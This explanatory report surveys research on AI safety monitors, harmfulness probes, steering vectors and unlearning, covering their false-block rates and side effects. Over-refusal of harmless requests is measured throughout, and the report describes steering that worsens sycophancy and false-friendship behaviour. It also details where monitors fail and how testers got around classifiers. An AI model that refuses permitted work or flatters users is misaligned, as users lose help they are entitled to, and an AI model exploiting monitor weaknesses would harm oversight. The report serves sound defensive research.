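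Qwen 2.5 32B can also usually tell the two requests apart when asked directly. Schwarz showed it both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in 295 of 302 trials (about 98%), while the AdvBench-and-Alpaca probe on the same model ranked 132 of the 151 pairs correctly (about 87%). But choosing between two requests, like ranking a pair, doesn't require a single threshold that works for every pair. The model might still judge many of the permitted requests too harmful if it saw them alone.

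These results suggest that the problem is mostly in the probe's training data, not in what the model represents. They don't show how much of the distinction would remain if both requests in a pair used the same vocabulary. An operator also couldn't train the probe on matched pairs alone. In the two-number model, the bomb request and the siege question differ by (0, 3), so a probe built from those two would score requests only on how much they ask for instructions, and might block recipes.

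### Phrasing and trigger words

Probes can also learn features of the training examples that have nothing to do with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of several models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test requests from the same collections as the training requests, but could be far less accurate on other collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B identified only 0.4% of AdvBench's requests as harmful. Simple classifiers based on words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, which suggests that those tests don't require much understanding of a request.

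To separate phrasing from content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its phrasing. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests from two of the collections, the probes flagged at most 17% of the paraphrases. The content was harmless both times, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

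Wang and colleagues also report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Schwarz's five main probes flagged 0% to 1.2%. The two studies used different layers, classifiers, thresholds and ways of combining tokens, so the benchmark doesn't give a single false-block rate for probes in general. Schwarz's figures show that a low rate on XSTest doesn't guarantee a low rate on other permitted requests.

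A probe can reach a high AUROC before the model has learned much. Maruyama and Pace built harmfulness probes at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start, when the model's weights were still almost random. Even a random network's activations depend on which tokens it receives, so a probe on them can detect particular words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at these early points fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, AUROC on the rewritten prompts was high, so the finished model seems to represent more than particular words. These findings agree with Wang and colleagues' results, but the evidence is weaker than that from the other studies. It comes from an exploratory post about a single model, and the automatic screening on the forum LessWrong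 rejected the post.

### Alarming but harmless prompts

Researchers can also use XSTest for training, because it contrasts 250 safe prompts of ten types with 200 unsafe ones that use similar words. "How can I kill a person?" is the counterpart of the Python question. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest for four models and tested each on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The activations had a clear advantage over the text when the training data made individual words less informative.

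Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal benchmark. Tsatsos used 1,319 of its prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and 655 that are toxic. The same kind of probe, trained on all of XSTest, had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. These are the shares of prompts that the probes flagged at their default threshold:

| Prompts | Share flagged |
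|---|---|
| Toxic (OR-Bench) | 59–81% |
| Alarming but harmless (OR-Bench) | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0–3% |

These probes would wrongly block roughly a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous and miss 19% to 41% of toxic requests, so the last row alone makes them look safer to deploy than they are.

Moving the threshold doesn't reliably help, because scores shift from one set of prompts to another. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An operator who copied a threshold from a published benchmark could miss most of the requests they wanted to block.

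Tsatsos also applied the probes, without retraining, to newer models built from the same four. The probes had similar AUROCs on the newer models, but on one group of them they flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the original models. After a model update, an operator would need to measure the false-block rate again, even if the probe still ranked requests well.

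### Monitors and the model's own refusals

Chatbots already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor is useful only if it catches some that the chatbot would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. But a monitor can catch more harmful requests simply by flagging more requests overall, so a fair comparison must hold false alarms constant.

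Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made this comparison for 38 activation-based monitors on 15 models. Their main test had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded or disguised. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%.

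They read activations at two points. The first is the end of the user's request, when the model has processed all of it. The second is the last of a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the start of the reply, where the activations also reflect what the model is about to write. One monitor, Latent Guard, measures whether an activation is closer to the average for harmful or for harmless examples. Each figure below is the median across the models.

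| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32% |
| Text-only classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Probes worked best on activations from just before the reply, but mostly because those activations indicate whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues checked this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that measured only harmfulness would be the same for both models, so it couldn't predict which one refused. The researchers used a statistic that is 0 for such a score. It was 0.04 for Latent Guard at the end of the request, 0.23 for Latent Guard just before the reply, and 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

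The probe's advantage over the model's refusals is probably smaller than it looks. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a listed phrase, and many cautious replies contain none. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

Some probes trained on 500 or 2,000 examples of each kind clearly beat the model's refusals when the harmless prompts had alarming wording, such as a request for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. With its threshold set on these prompts, a linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But at the same threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests disguised in the style of an attack, while the model refused about 4% of them.

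This comparison matters less to an operator with its own topic rule. A model has no general tendency to refuse questions about siege warfare, so it would refuse few of them. For the same reason, activations just before the reply would reveal little about the school's rule unless the prompt told the model to follow it. The school would have to rely on what the activations represent about the request itself, and the monitors using that information did no better than classifiers using only the text.

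### Who decides what counts as harmful

Error rates from these studies also depend on how the researchers labelled the requests. Wang and colleagues used the simplest method, counting every request in AdvBench as harmful and every one in Alpaca as harmless. XSTest's labels reflect what a well-calibrated model should refuse in most applications. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation step, and Tsatsos notes that they are not an independent standard of harm.

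Schwarz labelled a request harmful if fulfilling it would "materially enable, facilitate, or carry out harm". Dangerous vocabulary alone didn't make a request harmful, and authorisation counted only if the request mentioned it. Schwarz rejected pairs whose labels weren't clear. When GPT-5.6 judged the requests separately, it agreed with 97% of the harmful labels and 91% of the harmless ones. The 9% disagreement on harmless requests can't explain why some probes blocked most of them, but it could affect a comparison between probes that blocked 5% and 10%.

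The Llama probe blocked 897 of the 900 requests in Schwarz's pairs. Almost half of those blocks are errors for an operator that allows research and moderation, but all of them are correct for a school that wants no discussion of the subjects at all. This suggests that a probe trained on broad examples comes closer to enforcing a ban on subjects than a ban on harmful actions, though the pairs don't show how the Llama probe would treat neighbouring topics.

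### Probes in use at AI companies

AI companies report much lower false-block rates than most of these studies. The rates describe different groups of requests, however.

| Test | Requests | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, five main probes | Permitted requests in the 70 main pairs | 69–99% |
| Tsatsos | Alarming but harmless prompts | 29–42% |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe | Harmless security conversations | 11.5% |
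| Google DeepMind, selected probe | Harmless single security questions | 6.7% |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe | Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, first-stage probe | All traffic | 5.5% (sent for a second check) |
| Anthropic, whole system | All traffic | 0.05% |

The Google DeepMind figures come from Kramár and colleagues' tests of probes for cyberattack requests, not from live use. The harmless security questions resemble attacks, so they are the closest equivalent to the permitted requests in Schwarz's pairs. A major difference is that Kramár and colleagues included similar questions, labelled by security experts, in the probe's training data. That fits the improvement Schwarz found when training on matched pairs. The harmless conversations resemble attacks that become malicious over several turns, but they stay harmless throughout.

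The 6.7% and 11.5% may reflect only 10 and 7 errors, since they match test sets of 149 questions and 61 conversations. They also depend on the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using ordinary prompts and attacks but no harmless security questions. A threshold chosen with those questions in mind might have blocked fewer of them but missed more attacks.

Full language models weren't clearly better than the probe at classifying the requests. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations their probe read, instructions for detecting attacks, and it flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.7%, the same as the probe, but it missed 16% of short attack requests, while the probe missed 9%. Even a model that can reason about the text therefore has difficulty telling an attack from a similar question.

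*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight, and decides whether to block. In a background trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent on would have been blocked.

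The probe thus selects which exchanges to send on, and its false alarms mostly just use extra computing time. If it had blocked everything it sent on, it would have stopped about one exchange in 18. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, the first of which checks only whether the content is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

The 0.05% figure is a poor measure of how often the system blocks a scientist's legitimate question. It is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, and it includes any correct blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a legitimate question about dangerous pathogens or chemicals, and the system blocks 40% of these questions. That would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did,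 but they don't give the rates.

Anthropic's probe also has more information than the probes in Schwarz's study, because it keeps monitoring the exchange while the model replies. Two similar questions about a toxin may get very different answers, one about its history and the other about its production. In a test on about 7,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, the best probe on its own missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a large set of ordinary chats. That is a strong result for detecting harmful help, but the ordinary chats provide little evidence about how often the probe would wrongly block permitted requests on the same topic as the harmful ones.

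Comparisons between versions of the system also need care. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the earlier version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's 0.05% with that figure, but their own table lists 0.073% for their version of the earlier design. The table also lists 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs without a probe. The new system flagged slightly more traffic than those two, but it cost far less to run and testers found fewer ways around it.

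## Do steering vectors change only what they are meant to change?

A probe that confuses two topics may block the wrong requests, but it doesn't change the model's activations. A steering vector does, so it can also alter behaviour unrelated to the blocked topic. The size of this side effect depends partly on how much the vector's direction overlaps with directions that matter for other behaviour.

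### The arithmetic of overlap

Let v be a steering vector of length 1, and let w be another direction of length 1, such as one that tracks how cautious the model is. The model's reading along w is w·h, where h is the activation. Steering with strength α changes it to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and w. The shift is α cos θ, whatever the request is about.

| Angle between v and w | cos θ | Shift along w at α = 8 | Shift along w at α = 16 |
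|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Suppose a model refuses a request when its reading along w is above 3, and a harmless question has a reading of 1. A developer steers the model towards a formal tone with a vector at 80° to w. At strength 8 the reading rises to 2.4 and the model still answers. At strength 16 it rises to 3.8 and the model refuses. The tone may hardly change between the two strengths, because there is a limit to how formal a reply can be, but the shift along w keeps growing.

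Accidental overlaps are usually much smaller than this. At strength 8, the overlap of 0.015 from the earlier superposition example gives a shift of only 0.12. Steering one behaviour is therefore more likely to have a large side effect on another when the model represents the two in similar ways.

The formula is exact only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers transform the result, and behaviour needn't change in proportion to the steering strength α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of α mathematically and checks the predictions on eleven models. Too little steering doesn't produce the intended behaviour, and too much ruins the model's output. The paper also finds cases where the effect doesn't consistently grow with strength.

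### Three kinds of specificity

Most researchers who check for side effects test whether the steered model still writes fluently and answers general knowledge questions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call preserving these abilities general specificity and add two stricter kinds. Control specificity means preserving behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour on inputs unlike those used to build the vector.

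They mainly targeted over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer such requests, and checked whether the models still refused harmful ones.

The study compared five ways of finding a steering vector. One takes the difference between average activations, and another uses the weights of a linear probe. Two train the vector on example replies, and the fifth removes the vector's overlap with a direction for correct refusals. In the main experiment, the training examples for the first four methods also included harmful requests paired with refusals, so every method had some protection against weakening correct refusals.

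These are the results for the difference between averages, before and after steering:

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safe replies to plainly harmful requests | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 62% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 49% → 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 29% → 29% |

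The models mostly kept their general ability and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, and most of the losses were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was a trained vector that lowered Qwen's general knowledge score by 29 percentage points. Gemma's unchanged score is weak evidence that steering preserved its knowledge, since guessing on the four-option test would score about 25%.

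However, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell in all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the model and method. An operator who ran only the usual checks would have approved most of these vectors.

The problem also occurs when steering targets behaviors other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to answer from a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models got better at this and could still answer from memory when they had no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

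### Which behaviours move together

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviour. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, aiming to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias.

An operator's block adds refusal, whereas Siu and colleagues only suppressed it, because earlier work had found that steering towards refusal makes models refuse everything. Their results therefore show which behaviours are connected to refusal, but not what happens when an operator adds it.

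They measured side effects with

E = √(average of (steered score − original score)²).

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of four scores moves by 20 percentage points and the others stay the same, the average change is 5 points but E is 10. The table gives E in percentage points.

| Behaviour measured | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
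| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The social behaviours include sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and user retention (trying to build a false friendship with the user). Both became significantly worse after refusal steering. Across the social behaviours, 99% of the squared change was for the worse, whereas 70% of the squared change in honesty and factuality was an improvement.

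The figures for refusal probably understate the side effects of a vector that works, because they are averages over five methods, three of which hardly changed refusal in the validation tests.

None of the interventions affected reasoning much. On a separate test with long documents, the largest change was 6.1 percentage points, or 11 of 180 questions. This is good news for operators who worry that steering will make a model less capable, but it also means a reasoning test would miss most of the changes in the table.

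Side effects also varied between models. Suppressing refusal made Llama much worse on tests of explicit bias and moral judgement, but had a negligible effect on Qwen's scores. Reducing one form of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Results were more consistent across three sizes of Qwen, where social behaviours were always the most sensitive to refusal steering. An operator who switches to a different family of models would need to repeat the tests.

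Some of the side effects come from steering too strongly. In the main experiments, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, the side effects of refusal and hallucination steering often more than doubled. Conditional steering reduced the side effects but didn't remove them.

### When a side effect isn't a fault

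A steering vector may change some behaviours together because they overlap. The sycophancy test measures whether a model goes along with the user, and a model can avoid doing so by declining. In the user retention test, a model can pass by politely explaining that it can't be the user's friend. A vector that only stopped the model from refusing would therefore probably worsen its results on both tests. To that extent, the tests measure the intended change in another setting, and no choice of direction could remove refusal without affecting the results.

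This explanation is harder to apply to Llama's moral judgement, which Siu and colleagues tested with multiple-choice questions about short dilemmas. Answering these correctly doesn't involve declining anything. The same vector had a negligible effect on Qwen, which also suggests the link isn't necessary.

The scores for social behaviours are less certain than those for reasoning. GPT-4o judged about 110 replies for each behaviour, and in earlier work its agreement with human judges was good but well short of perfect. Siu and colleagues treat these results as trends rather than precise measurements.

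### From one refusal direction to several

Much of this research builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction controls refusal. They found it by subtracting a model's average activation for harmless instructions from its average for harmful ones. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. If refusal depended only on this direction, an operator could check whether a steering vector affects refusal by measuring the angle between the two.

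A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compares 11 refusal directions. The cosine between any two is typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53° to 66°, and a few pairs are close to perpendicular. Even so, steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together.

The overlap formula partly explains this. If two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5, a push of 8 along one is also a push of 4 along the other. Adding any one direction strongly enough therefore activates the others too, so steering with them makes refusal look simpler than it is.

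Removing a direction shows the differences more clearly. When the researchers removed the direction for unsafe requests, refusals of those requests fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat the model as a human being. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar separation in Gemma 2 9B. One direction for refusing harmful requests and another for refusals about the model itself were 75° apart, and removing either one mainly reduced its own kind of refusal.

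Two steering vectors can work through mostly the same parts of a model even when the angle between them is wide. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made refusal vectors for two small models with three different methods. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, about 10% of the connections between the model's components were usually enough to reproduce at least 85% of the steering effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others.

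Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of the numbers in a vector to zero and keep most of its effect on refusal. Much of a typical refusal vector therefore seems unnecessary. Vectors with more zeros might have fewer side effects, but these experiments measured only refusal and fluency.

### Does the angle predict the side effects?

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap with the refusal direction explains why steering for unrelated traits can affect safety. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness. For each vector, they measured its cosine similarity to the refusal direction and how steering changed the share of harmful requests the model answered.

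For one kind of disguised request, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Vectors that pointed towards refusal made the models answer fewer harmful requests, and vectors that pointed away made them answer more. The five correlations are strong, but the reported statistics imply that each rests on only about nine vectors.

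The same overlap affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, steering with a vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased wrongful refusals, while steering with one that pointed away reduced them. A developer who steers for an unrelated trait could therefore make a model refuse more harmless requests without changing any rule about topics.

To test whether the overlap was a cause, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

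v′ = v − (v·r)r.

Here r is the refusal direction, with length 1. If v also has length 1 and is at 60° to r, then v·r is 0.5, and the calculation subtracts half of r from v. The new vector is at right angles to r and has a length of about 0.87. By the overlap formula, adding it doesn't change the reading along r.

Removing the overlap made the average change in the share of harmful requests answered about 15% to 25% smaller in the five larger models and 11% smaller in the smallest. The refusal direction therefore causes part of the side effect, but most of it remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves other directions too, and that later layers can recreate a shift along r after the steering vector is added.

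This is compatible with the strong correlations, which show that vectors with more overlap have larger effects but don't show that the whole effect passes through r. A vector that points away from r probably also points away from other refusal directions, since many of them overlap.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that the angle between steering vectors was a much poorer guide to side effects. They measured 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, about 50 per model, they varied the steering strength and had another model score the replies on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best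 alternative similarity measure explained 23%. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal.

The side effects between two behaviours can depend on which one the developer steers. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The angle between the two steering vectors is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict both results.

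Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through later layers. If a matrix A represents that change, the shift along w is roughly α w·(Av), and swapping v and w can change the result. Using only text from the unsteered model, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases they flagged.

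The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues' correlations come from harmful requests that challenge the model's refusals, where a little steering may change whether the model refuses. Ong and colleagues averaged over 96 prompts, of which only 16 concerned borderline safety questions. Refusal would rarely arise in the rest, such as a request to fix some code, so their average could hide effects that appear only near the boundary between refusing and complying. Even a vector that overlaps little with refusal is therefore worth testing, and a large overlap is a good reason to test carefully.

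Ong and colleagues' results are also encouraging in some respects. At least half of the pairs had no significant side effect, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 7% to 8% of its range. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's detection of harmful intent affected only 9 other behaviours, while steering its initiative affected 36.

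About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. Some of this is expected, because a model that takes more initiative will usually explain more. But when Ong and colleagues scored replies from unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation. This suggests that steering makes these behaviours change together more than they do in the model's ordinary replies.

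### Why one direction may not fix over-refusal

An operator whose model refuses too much might try removing the refusal direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model legitimate tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that sounded dangerous, and counted refusals as over-refusals. One task was to say whether a sentence about killing was positive or negative.

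| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusals | 55% | 25% |
| Correct refusals of harmful requests | 65% | 20% |

The model lost more correct refusals than wrongful ones. Maskey and colleagues explain this by how its activations are arranged. In the middle layers, requests cluster by task. The translation requests that the model wrongly refuses are in the same cluster as the ones it answers, only a short distance away. The direction from answered to refused requests depends on the task.

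By contrast, the direction for refusing harmful requests is similar across tasks, so one vector can represent it well. The difference is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose there are T tasks, and that the over-refusal directions u₁, …, u_T all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their average, scaled to length 1, is

(u₁ + … + u_T) / √T.

The steering vector's overlap with each task's own direction is 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks. With four tasks, the overlap is 0.5, so moving each task by 4 along its own direction requires a strength of 8. When the model is translating, much of that push is along directions that matter only for the other three tasks, where it may cause side effects. If all four tasks shared one direction, a strength of 4 would be enough.

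Real directions are not this distinct, and how much they differ depends on the model. Maskey and colleagues measured how well the single best direction represents the directions from different tasks:

| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The difference is large only in Llama. In Gemma, the overall directions for over-refusal and for refusing harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.67 in Llama. Steering Gemma by 8 along one direction would move it by 7.2 along the other, so steering could hardly reduce over-refusal without reducing correct refusals. For Gemma, the main obstacle may be this similarity rather than variation in over-refusal between tasks.

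The evidence for Llama is also limited. All 48 over-refusals in the first set of prompts came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. A larger set covered twelve tasks, but two-thirds of its 233 over-refusals came from requests for the keywords of a passage. Still, the task clearly affected how often Llama refused. It wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation requests but only 3 of 186 requests to label parts of speech.

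Goyal and Daumé had more success with the same Llama model. Their vector, a difference between averages, made the model answer more harmless requests that sound alarming, while safety on plainly harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. They built it from examples of over-refusal and included harmful requests that the model should still refuse. Maskey and colleagues removed a direction built from harmful requests, which unsurprisingly disrupted correct refusals more. The prompts and measures also differed, but the comparison suggests that a single direction can reduce over-refusal while disrupting fewer correct refusals if its training examples contain the distinction the operator wants to preserve.

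## What else is lost when knowledge of a topic is removed?

Unlearning changes the model's weights, so an operator can't switch it off for some requests, as they can with steering. A school that removed knowledge of explosives would remove it for the chemistry teacher as well as the pupils. If the loss spread to the chemistry of oxidisers, the assistant would probably answer questions about them badly instead of refusing, and the school would find bad answers harder to notice than refusals.

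### Forget sets and retain sets

In unlearning, developers usually specify the intended boundary only through two collections of text, the forget set and the retain set. Permitted material close to the target topic often appears in neither.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) compiled such sets for biology and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The benchmark (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the researchers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge instead of the most hazardous knowledge.

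Their biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions. For the retain set, they collected general biology papers and excluded any that contained keywords from the questions' topics. For the cybersecurity forget set, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass" and kept only passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail. They built the cybersecurity retain set by searching for terms like "databases" and "operating systems". An introductory chapter on viruses or a guide to setting up a firewall would probably be in neither set.

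Li and colleagues didn't end up training on these retain sets. Their method worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, because similar text could teach the model the removed material again. They instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which contains even less information about the boundary between dangerous and ordinary virology.

### How RMU removes knowledge

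The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It starts with two copies of the model, one to train and one to keep frozen for comparison. The developer picks a layer, usually an early one, and a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. For each token of forget text, training pushes the activation at that layer towards c·u, where c sets the size of the push. For each token of retain text, it holds the activation close to the frozen model's. The quantity to minimise is

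average of |a′ − c·u|² over forget text + α × average of |a′ − a|² over retain text.

Here a′ is the trained model's activation, a is the frozen model's, and α sets the importance of the retain text. Li and colleagues used an α of 1,200 for Zephyr 7B, one of their three models, and changed the weights only in layers 5 to 7. The direction of u has no meaning. The researchers found that unusually large activations in early layers are hard for later layers to process, so the model can no longer answer.

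The formula doesn't mention text outside the two sets, but the invented two-number model from earlier shows what can happen to it. The bomb request is at (3, 3), the question about titrating an acid at (0, 3), and the question about gunpowder and sieges at (3, 0). Suppose the school puts the first in the forget set and the second in the retain set, and that training adds a linear function of the activation, D(a). Training makes D(3, 3) equal to some large push p and D(0, 3) equal to zero. Because D is linear,

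D(3, 0) = D(3, 3) − D(0, 3) = p.

The siege question therefore gets the same push as the bomb request, although it was in neither set. Adding it to the retain set doesn't help, because D(3, 0) and D(0, 3) would then both be zero. That would make D(3, 3) zero too, and the model would keep its knowledge of bombs. Real models have thousands of dimensions and aren't linear, so they have more ways to treat the three requests differently. But training doesn't encourage this unless the retain set requires it.

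### What RMU removed in 2024

Li and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from three models that were among the best open models of their size at the time. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
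| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

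The models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had meant to preserve. The first three rows don't show this loss, because they cover only hazardous knowledge, which fell close to guessing, and general knowledge, which fell by only one or two points. Zephyr lost more of its advantage over guessing on the virology questions (about 97%) than on the hazardous biology questions (about 84%).

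The overall MMLU score hardly reflects this. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 26.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

The damage was mostly confined to the nearest subjects. College biology scores fell by at most five points, and chemistry, which the researchers didn't try to remove, hardly changed. RMU's internal boundary seems to lie between virology and general biology, at least on these tests.

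Li and colleagues also removed three harmless subjects from Zephyr, using textbooks as the forget sets. The results varied widely by subject.

| Removed subject | Score on it | Permitted neighbour | Score on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |

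The law textbooks may well have covered jurisprudence, the theory of law. If so, the forget set included the permitted subject, and the fault lay in how the researchers stated the boundary. Mathematics seems little affected only because Zephyr was barely better than guessing to begin with, and Zephyr lost more than half of that small advantage.

### Better scores since then

Several newer methods improve on RMU's main benchmark scores. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations while the model runs. On Zephyr, it lowered the hazardous cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower hazardous scores than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. But its method still uses Wikitext as the retain set, and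 according to the paper, a low WMDP score alone doesn't show that a model has forgotten selectively.

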